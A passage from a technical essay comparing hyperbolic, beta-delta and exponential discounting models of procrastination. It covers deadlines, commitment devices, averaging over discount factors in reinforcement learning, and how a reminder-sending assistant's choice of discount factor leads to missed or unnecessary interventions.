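An exponential discounter with a γ below 0.9 would also leave the parcel unsent, because waiting a day loses them 1 and saves them 10(1 − γ). But they would plan from the start to put it off for as long as possible, whereas the person with present bias sincerely plans to send it tomorrow. A deadline tomorrow would therefore help the person with present bias keep to their own plan, but would force the exponential discounter to act against theirs.

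If the effort of finishing a task grows by half with each postponement and waiting has no other drawback, a person with a β of 1/2 postpones at every opportunity. After ten postponements, the task takes about 58 times the original effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that losses from procrastination can grow exponentially with the size of a project only if its graph contains a long series of chances to put off the same thing.

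They also show how a deadline can help. A student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β is 1/2. At first, she plans to do one project in the second week and one in the third. When the second week arrives, this plan seems to cost 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both projects to the last week seems to cost 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, the two projects cost 9 but she values the reward at 8, so she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, the student completes the course.

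### Why an exponential model gives no reason to offer a commitment

The deadline works by removing an option. Kleinberg and Oren observe that this can never help a time-consistent person, who already follows the plan they consider best. Removing an option either leaves that plan available and changes nothing, or rules it out and makes the person worse off by their own standards.

Suppose the assistant can offer to lock the television until the person has recovered. In the far state of the example, without the longer route, a sophisticated person accepts the lock, and would give up a little to get it, because it raises the value of going on from 0.08 to 0.125. A naive person expects to reach recovery anyway, so they might accept the lock but wouldn't give up anything for it. In the near state, both refuse, because television now is worth more to them than recovery later. The assistant therefore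 has to offer the lock early, whereas a reminder has to come at the moment of temptation because its effect lasts only one step.

Suppose the assistant models the person as an exponential discounter. If γ is below 0.74, the model predicts that the person will refuse the lock in every state. If γ is above 0.74, it predicts that they won't need one. Offering the lock achieves nothing in either case, so if the offer carries any penalty for the assistant, the best policy is never to make it. With a low γ, the assistant could still decide to lock the television without asking, because the lock would leave recovery as the only reward. But an exponential model can't represent someone who would welcome the lock.

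Moore and colleagues write that it is unclear whether an assistant with an exponential model can plan commitments. This comparison suggests that an assistant with a single fixed factor can't plan commitments that the person is free to refuse.

It is harder to predict who would accept a commitment. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports an experiment in which few borrowers chose a structured repayment schedule, although the structure also benefited people who didn't choose it. This would be expected if most borrowers were present-biased without realizing it. But the survey measure of present bias didn't predict who chose the schedule, and another comparison using that measure was, if anything, evidence against this explanation. The measure is cruder than methods that use real incentives, so the study doesn't rule the explanation out. The results still suggest that an assistant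 shouldn't rely on a few survey questions to predict who will want a commitment.

### Removing the right options

When an assistant restricts someone's options, the obvious choice of which ones to remove can be wrong. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, a PhD student with a β of 1/3. Her degree is worth 24, so she gives up whenever the remaining work seems to take more than 8 units of effort. After a first project that takes 6 units, she can finish by one of three routes, with tasks that take 2, 2 and 2 units, or 1 and 6, or 1, 3 and 7. Her supervisor most wants her to do the 6-unit task in the second route.

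Left alone, Alice plans to do the three tasks that take 2 units of effort each, but she changes her mind twice and ends up on the path that takes the most effort. If the supervisor leaves only the path with the desired task, it seems to her at the start to take 6 + 7/3 = 8⅓ units, and she never begins. Removing only the task that takes 3 units solves the problem. Alice then starts because she intends to take the path that seems to take 8 units, and she switches to the desired path after the first project.

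In the main example of *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, a manager removes one shortcut from an engineer's project and adds a link partway along another. The engineer starts on the remaining shortcut, changes his mind at the new link, and does the thorough testing the manager wanted. Finding the smallest set of such changes is NP-hard even when the graph representing the project is close to a simple tree, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper gives an algorithm that is efficient when the graph is tree-like and its paths have only a few different total weights.

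Choosing which tasks to delete is hard even if the person has no present bias, because Belova and colleagues' proof of hardness also covers a β of 1. An exponential model therefore has a smaller computational advantage here than in ordinary planning.

A model that includes reversals can also help someone exploit them. Akagi and Kurashima show that a designer can sometimes get more work out of a person by promising a reward for a target that the person will never reach. The person makes progress, gives up, and receives nothing. This works best when β is low and δ is high. They warn that it could damage people's confidence and trust, and that it would do the most harm to those with the strongest present bias. In their model, it can't work on an exponential discounter, who never gives up midway.

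A designer who replaces the hyperbola with the more convenient β–δ form can still predict preference reversals, but may reach different conclusions about how to respond to them. Akagi and Kurashima compare their β–δ results with an earlier continuous-time model that uses the hyperbola. In both models, people give up midway. But in the hyperbolic model, unreachable targets never increase progress and splitting a reward into many small parts is always best, whereas in the β–δ model the best schedule depends on β and δ. Akagi and Kurashima don't know exactly why the results differ.

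### Whether the simulated person already reverses

Moore and colleagues say they leave preference reversal out of their formal model because it would require a person who replans and whose policy changes over time. But their equations already seem to produce it. In their theory, an end state with reward r has a value of r/(1 + k(ℓ − 1)), where ℓ is the number of steps to it from the person's current state. Since ℓ changes as the person moves, the person revalues both end states in every state. In the television example, someone who acts on these values heads for recovery but then stops for television.

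This makes the person a naive planner. In the formal model, their action depends only on the current state and whether the assistant intervenes, so it can't depend on an earlier plan, as a committed planner's would. The formula also assumes that the person will follow the chosen path to its end, which a sophisticated planner would question.

Moore and colleagues include no record of what the person intended earlier, and no way for the person to act on that intention. They note that their class of MDPs can represent a commitment task studied by Kurth-Nelson and Redish, in which taking one path rules out the small reward. But a naive person would see no reason to give anything up to take such a path.

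This also affects their account of unnecessary interventions, which they describe as cases where the person would have reached the goal unaided. Their formal condition requires only that the person prefers the goal in the current state. In the far state, a naive person meets this condition and still ends up watching television. A reminder there is wasted because it wears off before the person reaches the near state. The person needs the reminder four steps later, and the assistant can still send it then because it makes a new decision in every state.

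## Hyperbolic discounting as an average of exponential discounting

No single discount factor reproduces the choices of the person in the television example, but a weighted average of exponential curves with different factors reproduces the hyperbolic curve exactly. This average follows from treating a delayed reward as risky. A designer can replace the average with one typical factor, which gives a simple exponential model of the person, or solve the exponential problem for many factors and average the answers, which takes more work and can still give the wrong values.

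### Discounting as the risk of losing a reward

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat all the berries. If the berries have a 60 per cent chance of lasting until they are ripe, the bird should value them at 60 per cent of what ripe berries would be worth now. The discount d(t) is then the probability that a reward t steps away will still be there when the time comes.

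The hazard rate is the speed at which this probability falls, as a proportion of its current level:

h(t) = −d′(t)/d(t),

where d′(t) is the slope of the discount function at delay t. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the solution is d(t) = exp(−λt). This is exponential discounting with γ = exp(−λ), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105 per step, and a γ of 0.5 to about 0.69.

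For the hyperbola, the slope is −k/(1 + kt)², so the hazard rate is k/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the hazard rate starts at 1, drops to 0.5 after one step and reaches 0.125 after seven. A hyperbolic discounter therefore behaves as if most of the danger lay in the next few steps. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that in most settings there is no particular reason to expect the hazard rate to decline, since crows, for example, are as likely to come tomorrow as today.

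### When the hazard rate is unknown

In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that a constant risk leads to a hyperbolic curve if the person doesn't know how large the risk is. Suppose that half of all promised rewards survive each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, and that the person can't tell which kind they have. The chance of surviving the first step is 0.7. The chance of surviving two steps is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, so a reward that has survived the first step has a 76 per cent chance of surviving the second. A reward that has survived two steps has an 81 per cent chance of surviving the third. The chance rises, even though each reward's risk stays constant, because the safer kind makes up a growing share of the surviving rewards.

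Sozou's version has a continuous range of possible hazard rates. Their probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)·exp(−λ/k), so low hazard rates are the most likely and very high ones are rare. The chance that a reward survives until t is the average of exp(−λt) over this distribution:

∫ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The integral of exp(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, so the right-hand side equals

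(1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The result is exactly the hyperbola, and k turns out to be the mean hazard rate.

The average discount function depends on the shape of the distribution of hazard rates as well as its mean. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) lists the discount functions that follow from other distributions. For example, if every hazard rate between 0 and 2k is equally likely, the mean hazard rate is again k, but the average discount function is (1 − exp(−2kt))/(2kt). The table compares three cases in which the mean hazard rate is 1 per step.

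| Delay t | Hazard rate known to be 1 | Any hazard rate from 0 to 2 equally likely | Sozou's distribution (hyperbola, k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.125 |

### Keeping only the mean

The easiest way to get an exponential model from Sozou's result is to treat the hazard rate as known and equal to its mean. This gives the mean-hazard factor, γ = exp(−k), which is about 0.37 for a person with k = 1. Moore and colleagues describe this factor as the default in the economics literature. A designer can calculate it from k alone, without knowing anything about the task.

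The drawback is that k is the hyperbola's hazard rate at zero delay, where the rate is highest. The exponential model uses that rate at every delay, while the hyperbola's rate falls as the delay grows. The two curves have the same slope at zero delay, but the mean-hazard model discounts too heavily at every later delay. In the table, its weight at a delay of 7 is less than a hundredth of the hyperbola's.

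A small k doesn't solve this problem when the delays are long. For the person in the earlier $40 question, whose k is about 0.006 per day, $100 in a year is worth $31 under the hyperbola but $11 under the mean-hazard model.

The excess impatience can also change a predicted choice. In the near state of the television example, a person with k = 0.4 values recovery at 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.45 and television at 0.4, so they carry on. In the mean-hazard model, recovery is worth exp(−1.2) = 0.30, less than television, so the model predicts that they will stop.

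A designer could average the discount factors instead of the hazard rates. The mean of exp(−λ) is Sozou's integral at t = 1, which equals 1/(1 + k). This is the safe factor that Moore and colleagues propose for other reasons.

### Averaging the values

The alternative is to keep the whole distribution. If λ follows Sozou's distribution, the probability that γ = exp(−λ) is below some number g equals the probability that λ is above −ln g, which is g^(1/k). The density of γ is therefore

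w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1),

which statisticians call a Beta(1/k, 1) distribution. With k = 1, every factor between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A lower k shifts the distribution towards patient factors and a higher k towards impatient ones.

The average of γ^t over this distribution is 1/(1 + kt) at every delay. Since the value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, the average also works for whole policies. Fedus and colleagues show that, for any fixed policy π,

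Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫ w(γ)·Q_γ(s, a) dγ,

where Q_γ(s, a) is the value, at discount factor γ, of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and Q_hyp(s, a) is the hyperbolic value of doing the same. The hyperbolic value has no Bellman equation, but each exponential value on the right does, so a program can compute those with standard methods and then average them.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already used this idea in a model of how animals learn. The simulated animal consists of many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each micro-agent learns its own values, and the group chooses actions by vote. With 200 micro-agents, a hyperbola fitted the simulated animal's overall discounting almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999), and a few dozen gave a close approximation.

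Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that the micro-agents must keep separate values for the model to discount hyperbolically over a chain of states. They compared one wait of ten steps with a chain of ten states that each lasted one step. When all the micro-agents shared a single set of values, the model discounted hyperbolically over the single wait but exponentially over the chain, because it averaged again at every step and so multiplied the value by 1/(1 + k) each time. With k = 1, ten such steps reduce a reward to about a thousandth of its value, whereas the hyperbola reduces it to an eleventh. A designer who puts the one-step hyperbolic weight into the Bellman equation also gets an exponential discounter with a factor of 1/(1 + k). In 2009 it was still an open question whether animals and people discount a chain of short waits like one long wait.

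Fedus and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. They first tested it on a task called Pathworld, in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at its end. Each episode has a constant, hidden risk of death per step, drawn from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05. Averaging estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried.

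But an agent can still choose the best path when its value estimates are poor. The fourth and fifth paths are the best, with a value of 2.22 each, and an agent with a single factor of 0.975 chose one of them. An agent with the mean-hazard factor, exp(−0.05) or about 0.951, would rank the third path highest, which is worth 2.07.

The advantage of averaging also depends on knowing k. The error rose to 0.493 when Fedus and colleagues doubled k from its true value, and to 0.814 when they halved it, which is worse than the best single factor. An estimate of k from a short questionnaire is likely to be off by a factor of two. When the hidden risk followed a uniform distribution instead of Sozou's, averaging was only slightly more accurate than a factor of 0.975 (an error of 0.235 against 0.266).

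Fedus and colleagues tested their hyperbolic agent on Atari video games, a common test for reinforcement learning, and it beat a strong exponential agent in 14 of 19 games. However, an agent that learned values for the same set of discount factors but acted on exponential values did about as well. They conclude that the improvement came from learning about several time horizons at once, which helps a network represent the game, rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

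### How much work averaging takes

An assistant that averages has to solve the person's MDP separately for each discount factor, as Moore and colleagues note. If it is still learning how the person progresses, it has to repeat these calculations whenever it revises its transition probabilities. The solutions for a fixed set of factors don't depend on k, so the assistant can reuse them for the person with and without a reminder, changing only the weights.

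Using few factors saves computation but can distort the curve. With k = 1, more than half of the weight on a reward seven steps away comes from factors above 0.9. A program that uses ten evenly spaced factors from 0 to 0.9, each standing for the interval just above it, computes the value of recovery in the far state as 0.081 instead of 0.125. Fedus and colleagues therefore choose more of their factors close to 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) used a similar spacing in a small grid world with three hyperbolic agents that had different attitudes to risk. Three factors were enough to find the best plan for one agent, six for two agents, and ten for all three.

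In a neural network, the discount factors can share almost all the computation. Moghimi and colleagues report that learning with ten factors took less than 5 per cent longer than learning with one. But they trained each network on ten million steps of play, whereas a health app may get only a few hundred interactions with a user.

Averaging also requires a task that ends. Someone with k = 1 who receives a reward of 1 at every step forever values the rewards at 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove the corresponding result in continuous time. A program with a finite set of factors below 1 would still return a finite value, but it would depend mainly on the highest factor. The television example avoids this problem because each path ends in a single reward.

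### Averaging over different plans

Fedus and colleagues prove their formula for one fixed policy. Moore and colleagues use a different average to estimate hyperbolic values. For each discount factor, they take the value of the policy that is best under that factor, then average these values. The two averages can differ because different discount factors may have different best policies.

In the far state of the television example, factors below about 0.737 favour television, worth 0.4γ⁴, and those above favour recovery, worth γ⁷. With k = 1 all factors are equally likely, so the average of the best values is

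∫ 0.4γ⁴ dγ (from 0 to 0.737) + ∫ γ⁷ dγ (from 0.737 to 1) = 0.0174 + 0.1141 = 0.1315.

The best single plan is to go to recovery, and its hyperbolic value is 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125. The average, 0.1315, is about 5 per cent too high because it uses the value of television for the 74 per cent of discount factors under which television is better, while the person has to choose one plan. In terms of risk, 0.1315 would be the value of the choice to someone who learned the true hazard rate before making it. None of the three kinds of planner knows that rate.

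Averaging the best values for each discount factor can overestimate the value of the best single plan but never underestimate it, since using a separate plan for each factor can only raise the average. Moore and colleagues call their hyperbolic approximations unbiased, which is true of the discount curve and of the value of any fixed plan, but not of an average of best values.

The estimate is still exact for an action that leaves no later choice. In the near state, the average values of choosing television (0.4) and recovery (0.25) are correct. The estimate is too high only for actions that leave a later choice open. Suppose that in the far state the person could also quit at once for a reward of 0.13. All three kinds of hyperbolic planner would quit, because continuing is worth 0.125 to a naive or committed person and 0.08 to a sophisticated one. A model that averages best values would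 value continuing at 0.1315 and predict that the person will continue, so an assistant using it would conclude that no reminder is needed.

A designer can avoid the bias by evaluating the same plan under every factor. The example has only two plans to compare, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of states.

### What happens as time passes

Schultheis and colleagues raise a different objection to the method of Fedus and colleagues. The method's values and policy depend only on the current state, not on how much time has passed, so they say it can't represent preferences that reverse over time.

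If we take the story about risk literally, the person becomes more patient as time passes. A reward that has survived for t steps is probably one of the safer ones, so the person should lower their estimate of its hazard rate λ. By Bayes' rule, the new density of λ is proportional to exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt), which is another exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + kt).

Schultheis and colleagues simulated agents that learn in this way. In one task, an agent spent its income at first and switched to investing it once the risk of an early end seemed low enough. In another, an agent first moved to a small reward nearby and later left it for a larger one farther away. These agents' choices changed in the opposite direction from those of someone who abandons physiotherapy when television is close.

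Dasgupta and Maskin had made the same point against Sozou's account of hyperbolic discounting. In their example, a person decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April instead of an eight-hour one on 15 April. When April comes, many people would rather postpone it. But if the person discounts because the task might disappear, and it hasn't disappeared by the end of March, they should expect it to stay and be even more determined to do it on time. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. Sozou's result concerns the first, which is how someone compares two different pairs of rewards, one near and one distant. It doesn't explain the second, which is why the same person changes their mind about a single pair as it gets closer.

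The television example confirms this. Someone who starts in the far state with k = 1 and reaches the near state four steps later has a new mean hazard rate of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The chance that recovery survives three more steps is now (1 + 4)/(1 + 7) = 0.625, which is more than television's 0.4, so the person walks past. They would be tempted only if they forgot at every step what they had learned from the reward surviving so far.

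Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation for real changes of mind, based on uncertainty about when rewards will arrive. Each reward might arrive early, which adds more to the value of the larger one. As time passes without an early arrival, the larger reward loses more of its appeal, and the person may switch to the smaller one. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that the explanation based on risk also leaves out a simple dislike of waiting. A designer can therefore use Sozou's average as a mathematical tool without believing that users give up on recovery because they expect to lose it.

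### Weights that change with time

Moghimi and colleagues call fixed weights theoretically incoherent, because the agent restarts its discount curve at every step and so maximises no single objective. They instead change the weights as time passes. If factor γ has weight w at the start, its weight after t steps is proportional to w·γ^t. This is equivalent to the Bayesian update from the previous section, and the larger, more patient factors gradually come to dominate. The agent has to track elapsed time, so this becomes part of the state. Their algorithm evaluates the same next action under every factor, which avoids averaging over different plans.

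Moghimi and colleagues tested this agent on 50 Atari games, with k = 0.05 and ten discount factors. It scored higher than a version with fixed weights in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.9 per cent and a median of 18.1 per cent. Part of this improvement came from giving the agent the elapsed time. When the version with fixed weights also received the elapsed time, the new agent scored higher in 33 games, and the mean and median improvements fell to 15.7 and 8.0 per cent. The new agent also scored higher than an ordinary exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in 40 games, but the exponential agent did not receive the elapsed time.

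These scores measure how well a program plays, and a method that plays a game well may not describe people well. Moghimi and colleagues also report a simulation that they present as closer to human behaviour. In it, an investor can pay for one goal halfway through 30 periods and for another, worth twice as much, at the end. The hyperbolic agent achieved the early goal in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers interpret this as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture.

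But the agent never departs from the plan that was best at the start, and a different exponential factor would explain the result equally well. With k = 0.05, a reward in period 30 counts 0.7 times as much as one in period 15. An exponential factor of about 0.976 per period gives the same ratio, and therefore the same best plan, because the only rewards come in those two periods.

Moghimi and colleagues say that their solution assumes pre-commitment, so it describes a committed planner. The table compares this solution with the other ways of averaging, for a person with k = 1 who starts in the far state of the television example. The longer route avoids the television and reaches recovery after a delay of 9.

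| How the model averages | Value of the short route | Result with the short route only | Result with both routes | Matching planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor follows its own best plan | 0.1315 | Television | Television | None |
| All factors evaluate the same plan, and the person chooses again in each state | 0.125 | Television | Television | Naive |
| All factors evaluate what the person will really do later | 0.08 | Television | Recovery by the longer route | Sophisticated |
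| The weights change with elapsed time | 0.125 | Recovery | Recovery by the short route | Committed |

The first three methods use fixed weights, and all of them predict that a person with only the short route will set out for recovery and stop for television. So fixed weights can represent some reversals, and the objection that they can't is too broad. They produce a policy that depends only on the state, and such a policy can assign different actions to the near and far states. But they can't represent someone who acts differently in the same state at different times, like the simulated investor of Schultheis and colleagues.

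Restarting the discount curve at every step therefore accurately describes a user who changes their mind, so it doesn't need correcting. If the assistant used time-dependent weights, it would predict that a user who had come from the far state would walk past the television, and it would stay silent when they needed a reminder. It would also need the time at which the user made their plan, which is hard to define for someone who has started, lapsed and started again. Time-dependent weights suit a user who keeps to their resolutions, but in this example such a user reaches recovery without help.

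## How the choice of discount factor determines the assistant's errors

A designer who doesn't want to average over many discount factors has to pick one. Moore and colleagues choose it based more on the errors it leads the assistant to make than on how well the exponential curve fits the hyperbola. They look for a factor with which the assistant never fails to give a needed reminder. Among such factors, they prefer the one that causes the fewest unnecessary reminders.

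### Two kinds of error

Moore and colleagues define errors by comparing two assistants that know the same task and plan optimally. One correctly models the person as a hyperbolic discounter with parameter k, and the other models them as an exponential discounter with factor γ. The exponential assistant misses an intervention in a state if it sends no reminder where the hyperbolic assistant would send one. It makes an unnecessary intervention if it sends a reminder where the hyperbolic assistant would not.

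An assistant misses interventions when its model wrongly predicts that the person will choose the goal, and a pessimistic model avoids this error. Moore and colleagues call an exponential approximation conservative if it predicts the distractor in every state where a person who discounts hyperbolically would choose it, even if it also predicts the distractor in some states where the person would choose the goal.

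They then state a theorem that a conservative model leads to no missed interventions, provided the assistant also assumes that a reminder works fully, raising γ to 1 for one step. Under this assumption, a reminded person stops discounting for that step and chooses the goal because its reward is larger. The proof covers two reasons the exponential assistant might stay silent. It might expect the reminder to fail, which the assumption rules out, or it might expect the person to choose the goal unaided, which a conservative model never predicts when the person would in fact choose the distractor.

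### The largest conservative factor

Suppose the distractor pays r after a delay of a, and the goal pays 1 after a delay of a + Δ. The hyperbolic person chooses the distractor if r/(1 + ka) is at least 1/(1 + k(a + Δ)), which means

r ≥ (1 + ka)/(1 + k(a + Δ)).

The exponential model predicts the distractor if rγ^a is at least γ^(a+Δ), which means r ≥ γ^Δ. To be conservative whatever the distractor pays, the model must have a threshold no higher than the person's. The largest factor that achieves this is

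γ = ((1 + ka)/(1 + k(a + Δ)))^(1/Δ).

With this discount factor, the two thresholds are equal, so the model predicts the person's choice correctly for every r. The formula contains a and Δ, so the factor depends on the state.

The lowest value the state-specific factor can take is 1/(1 + k). Each further step of delay multiplies the hyperbolic weight by a ratio, which starts at 1/(1 + k) and rises with delay. With k = 1, the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The fraction in the formula is the product of the Δ ratios between the distractor and the goal, so the state-specific factor is their geometric mean and can't be lower than 1/(1 + k). It equals 1/(1 + k) when a = 0 and Δ = 1, which means the distractor comes on the next step and the goal one step later.

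This lowest value is the safe factor, γ = 1/(1 + k). A designer can calculate it from k alone, and it is the highest factor that is conservative in every state. With k = 1, for example, a factor of 0.6 is too high if a distractor on the next step has a reward of 0.55 and the goal comes one step later. The model assigns the goal a value of 0.6 and predicts that the person will choose it, but the person values it at 0.5 and takes the distractor.

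The mean-hazard factor, exp(−k), is lower still. The series for exp(k) is 1 + k + k²/2 and so on, with only positive terms, so exp(k) is greater than 1 + k for any positive k. Taking reciprocals gives exp(−k) < 1/(1 + k). The mean-hazard factor is therefore also conservative, but it makes the person look even less patient. At k = 5 the two factors are 0.007 and 0.167. (The appendix of Moore and colleagues drops a minus sign in its proof of this inequality and swaps two denominators in deriving the state-specific factor, but both results are correct.)

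These guarantees hold only if the designer knows the person's true k. If the estimate of k is too low, the discount factor will be too high and the assistant may miss interventions. Estimates from short questionnaires are noisy, so a cautious designer would use a k near the top of the plausible range. Some states leave room for error. In the near state of the television example, a factor of 0.5 is conservative for any k up to 7/3.

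### Errors in the television example

In the near state, television has a delay of 0 and recovery has a delay of 3. The table shows how large the reward for television must be before each model predicts that a person with k = 1 will choose it.

| Model of the person | Predicts television from a reward of | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.25 | None |
| Mean-hazard factor, 0.37 | 0.05 | Unnecessary reminders from 0.05 to 0.25 |
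| Safe factor, 0.5 | 0.125 | Unnecessary reminders from 0.125 to 0.25 |
| State-specific factor, 0.63 | 0.25 | None |
| Patient factor, 0.9 | 0.73 | Missed reminders from 0.25 to 0.73 |

If the reward from television were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the assistant would give an unnecessary reminder in 12.5 per cent of cases with the safe factor and in 20 per cent with the mean-hazard factor. With a factor of 0.9, it would fail to give a necessary reminder in 48 per cent of cases. At the usual reward of 0.4, every model in the table except the last predicts the right choice.

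Moore and colleagues prove more generally that a larger factor narrows the range of rewards that can lead to an unnecessary intervention. They measure this range by the ratio of the goal's reward to the distractor's. In the near state, an assistant that assumes full effect sends a reminder when the ratio is between 1 and 8 under the safe factor, and between 1 and 20 under the mean-hazard factor. Both ranges include the ratios from 1 to 4, where the person needs a reminder, so the measure overstates the number of unnecessary interventions. It still ranks two conservative factors correctly.

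The discount factor that exactly matches the person changes as they move. In the far state, where television has a delay of 4 and recovery a delay of 7, the matching factor is (5/8)^(1/3), or about 0.855. The person would choose television only if its reward were at least 0.625, but an assistant using the safe factor predicts they will choose it whenever its reward is at least 0.125. So the safe factor is much too pessimistic when both rewards are far away.

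The safe factor also makes the assistant too pessimistic when recovery comes long after television. For a person with k = 1 who can watch television on the next step, the matching factor is 0.5 if recovery comes one step after television, 0.63 for three steps, 0.74 for seven and 0.89 for thirty. With a gap of thirty steps, the person chooses television if it is worth at least 1/31 (about 0.03) as much as recovery. An assistant using the safe factor of 0.5 predicts that they would choose it even if it were worth only about a billionth as much.

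A designer who knows that the goal is always at least m steps farther away than the distractor can use a higher factor, (1 + mk)^(−1/m), without losing the guarantee. This factor is conservative in every state because it is the geometric mean of the m lowest ratios. For k = 1 and m = 30, it is 0.89 instead of 0.5. In physiotherapy, a designer might well know that recovery is weeks farther away than television without knowing the exact distance.

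Calculating the state-specific factor requires both distances, which an assistant often has to learn. Once it knows them, it can compare r/(1 + ka) with 1/(1 + k(a + Δ)) directly, which is no harder than calculating a separate factor for each state. In this simple setting, the state-specific factor is therefore useful mainly for deriving the safe factor.

### The length of a step

The safe factor also depends on the length of a step. Moore and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula. Suppose k is 0.7 per week. With weekly steps, the safe factor is 1/1.7, or 0.588 per week. With daily steps, k is 0.1 and the safe factor is 1/1.1 per day, which comes to 0.513 over seven days. As the steps get shorter, the weekly figure approaches exp(−0.7), or 0.497, which is what the mean-hazard factor gives per week at any step length.

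The difference arises because shorter steps allow choices between rewards that are closer together. A model with weekly steps includes no choice between television now and recovery tomorrow, so its safe factor doesn't have to cover one. If the person faces such a choice, the weekly factor can predict it wrongly. A factor of 0.588 per week is equivalent to 0.927 per day, while the person values tomorrow's recovery at 1/1.1, or 0.909. If television is worth 0.92, the person chooses it, but the model predicts that they won't. The step should therefore be no longer than the time between the person's actual decisions.

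When k per step is small, the choice between the two factors hardly matters. At 0.02 per day, somewhat above the values estimated from choices about money, the safe factor is 0.9804 and the mean-hazard factor is 0.9802. Even for a reward 100 days away, the two models give weights of 0.138 and 0.135. The hyperbola gives 0.333, so both models undervalue the reward greatly. The advantage that Moore and colleagues prove for the safe factor is therefore substantial only if the person discounts a lot within a single step.

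Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, found a similar dependence in economic models of saving. They solved a model of a sophisticated consumer with a β of 0.5 at different step lengths, adjusting all other parameters to match. With steps of a year, the model predicted that at some levels of wealth a windfall of one penny would make the consumer cut that year's spending by about 40 per cent. With steps of two weeks or less, such oddities disappeared and shortening the steps further barely changed the predictions. This stability depends on random shocks to the consumer's finances in each period, so it may not hold in a model of physiotherapy without randomness.

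For a person who discounts in the β–δ form, the safe factor per week falls toward zero as the steps get shorter. The argument about ratios works for any discount function whose ratios rise with delay, and the safe factor is then the weight on a reward one step away, which is βδ in the β–δ form. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1. With weekly steps, the safe factor is 0.7 per week. With daily steps it is 0.7 per day, or 0.08 per week, and with hourly steps it is practically zero per week. The step length has this effect because it determines how long the present lasts. Laibson and Maxted cite evidence that the extra weight on the present applies over minutes to days. An assistant that used the safe factor for steps that short would predict that the person gives in to almost any distraction.

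### When the assistant waits or gives up

The proof that a conservative model never misses an intervention leaves out two other reasons an assistant might not intervene. An assistant that plans ahead may expect the person to need so many reminders that recovery isn't worth the total penalty, or it may wait because a later reminder would be enough. Nofshin and colleagues describe both for the chainworld, where waiting until the person is closer to the goal reduces the number of reminders needed.

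The assistant can miss an intervention for either reason. As an example of the first, suppose television is available at every step with a reward of 0.15, and recovery has a delay of 6. A person with k = 1 values recovery at 1/7, or 0.143, so they are about to give in. A reminder that lowers k to 0.9 gets them through this step. At a delay of 5, they value recovery at 0.167 and continue without help, so they need only one reminder. An assistant using the safe factor predicts that they will need a reminder at delays of 6, 5, 4 and 3.

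Moore and colleagues give the assistant 1 if the person reaches the goal and −1 if they reach the distractor, so success is worth 2 more than failure. With a penalty of 0.6 per reminder, the exponential assistant expects a total penalty of 2.4 and gives up at once. The hyperbolic assistant expects a total penalty of 0.6 and sends the reminder. The exponential assistant misses this intervention even though its model is conservative and assumes that reminders have their full effect. This error is unlikely with the smaller penalties that Moore and colleagues use, because the assistant would have to expect more than 20 reminders at the main text's penalty of 0.1, or more than 10 at the appendix's penalty of 0.2.

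Waiting can cause a miss even when the penalty is small. Suppose television gives a reward of 0.45, and the person can walk towards it or take a route that avoids it. They can still turn back after one step along that route, but not later. They can also reach recovery by walking past the television. A reminder lowers k from 1 to 0.5.

| Where the person stands | Delay to television | Delay to recovery | Unaided choice | Choice after a reminder | Safe factor's prediction without a reminder |
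|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | Television | Recovery | Television |
| One step along the other route | 1 | 3 | Recovery | Recovery | Television |
| In front of the television | 0 | 4 | Television | Television | Television |

The person needs a reminder at the start, because reminders no longer work once the person is in front of the television. But the exponential assistant predicts that reminders always work. It calculates that the route that avoids the television takes two reminders, one at the start and one a step later, while waiting until the person is in front of the television takes only one. With a penalty of 0.1, it therefore waits and sends its reminder too late to persuade the person.

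The theorem does hold for an assistant that judges each state separately and sends a reminder whenever its model predicts that the person will choose the distractor without a reminder but not with one. Moore and colleagues, however, define the assistant as one that plans ahead, and for such an assistant the theorem needs a further condition to exclude cases like these. A designer could, for instance, forbid the assistant from postponing or dropping a reminder just to reduce its penalties.

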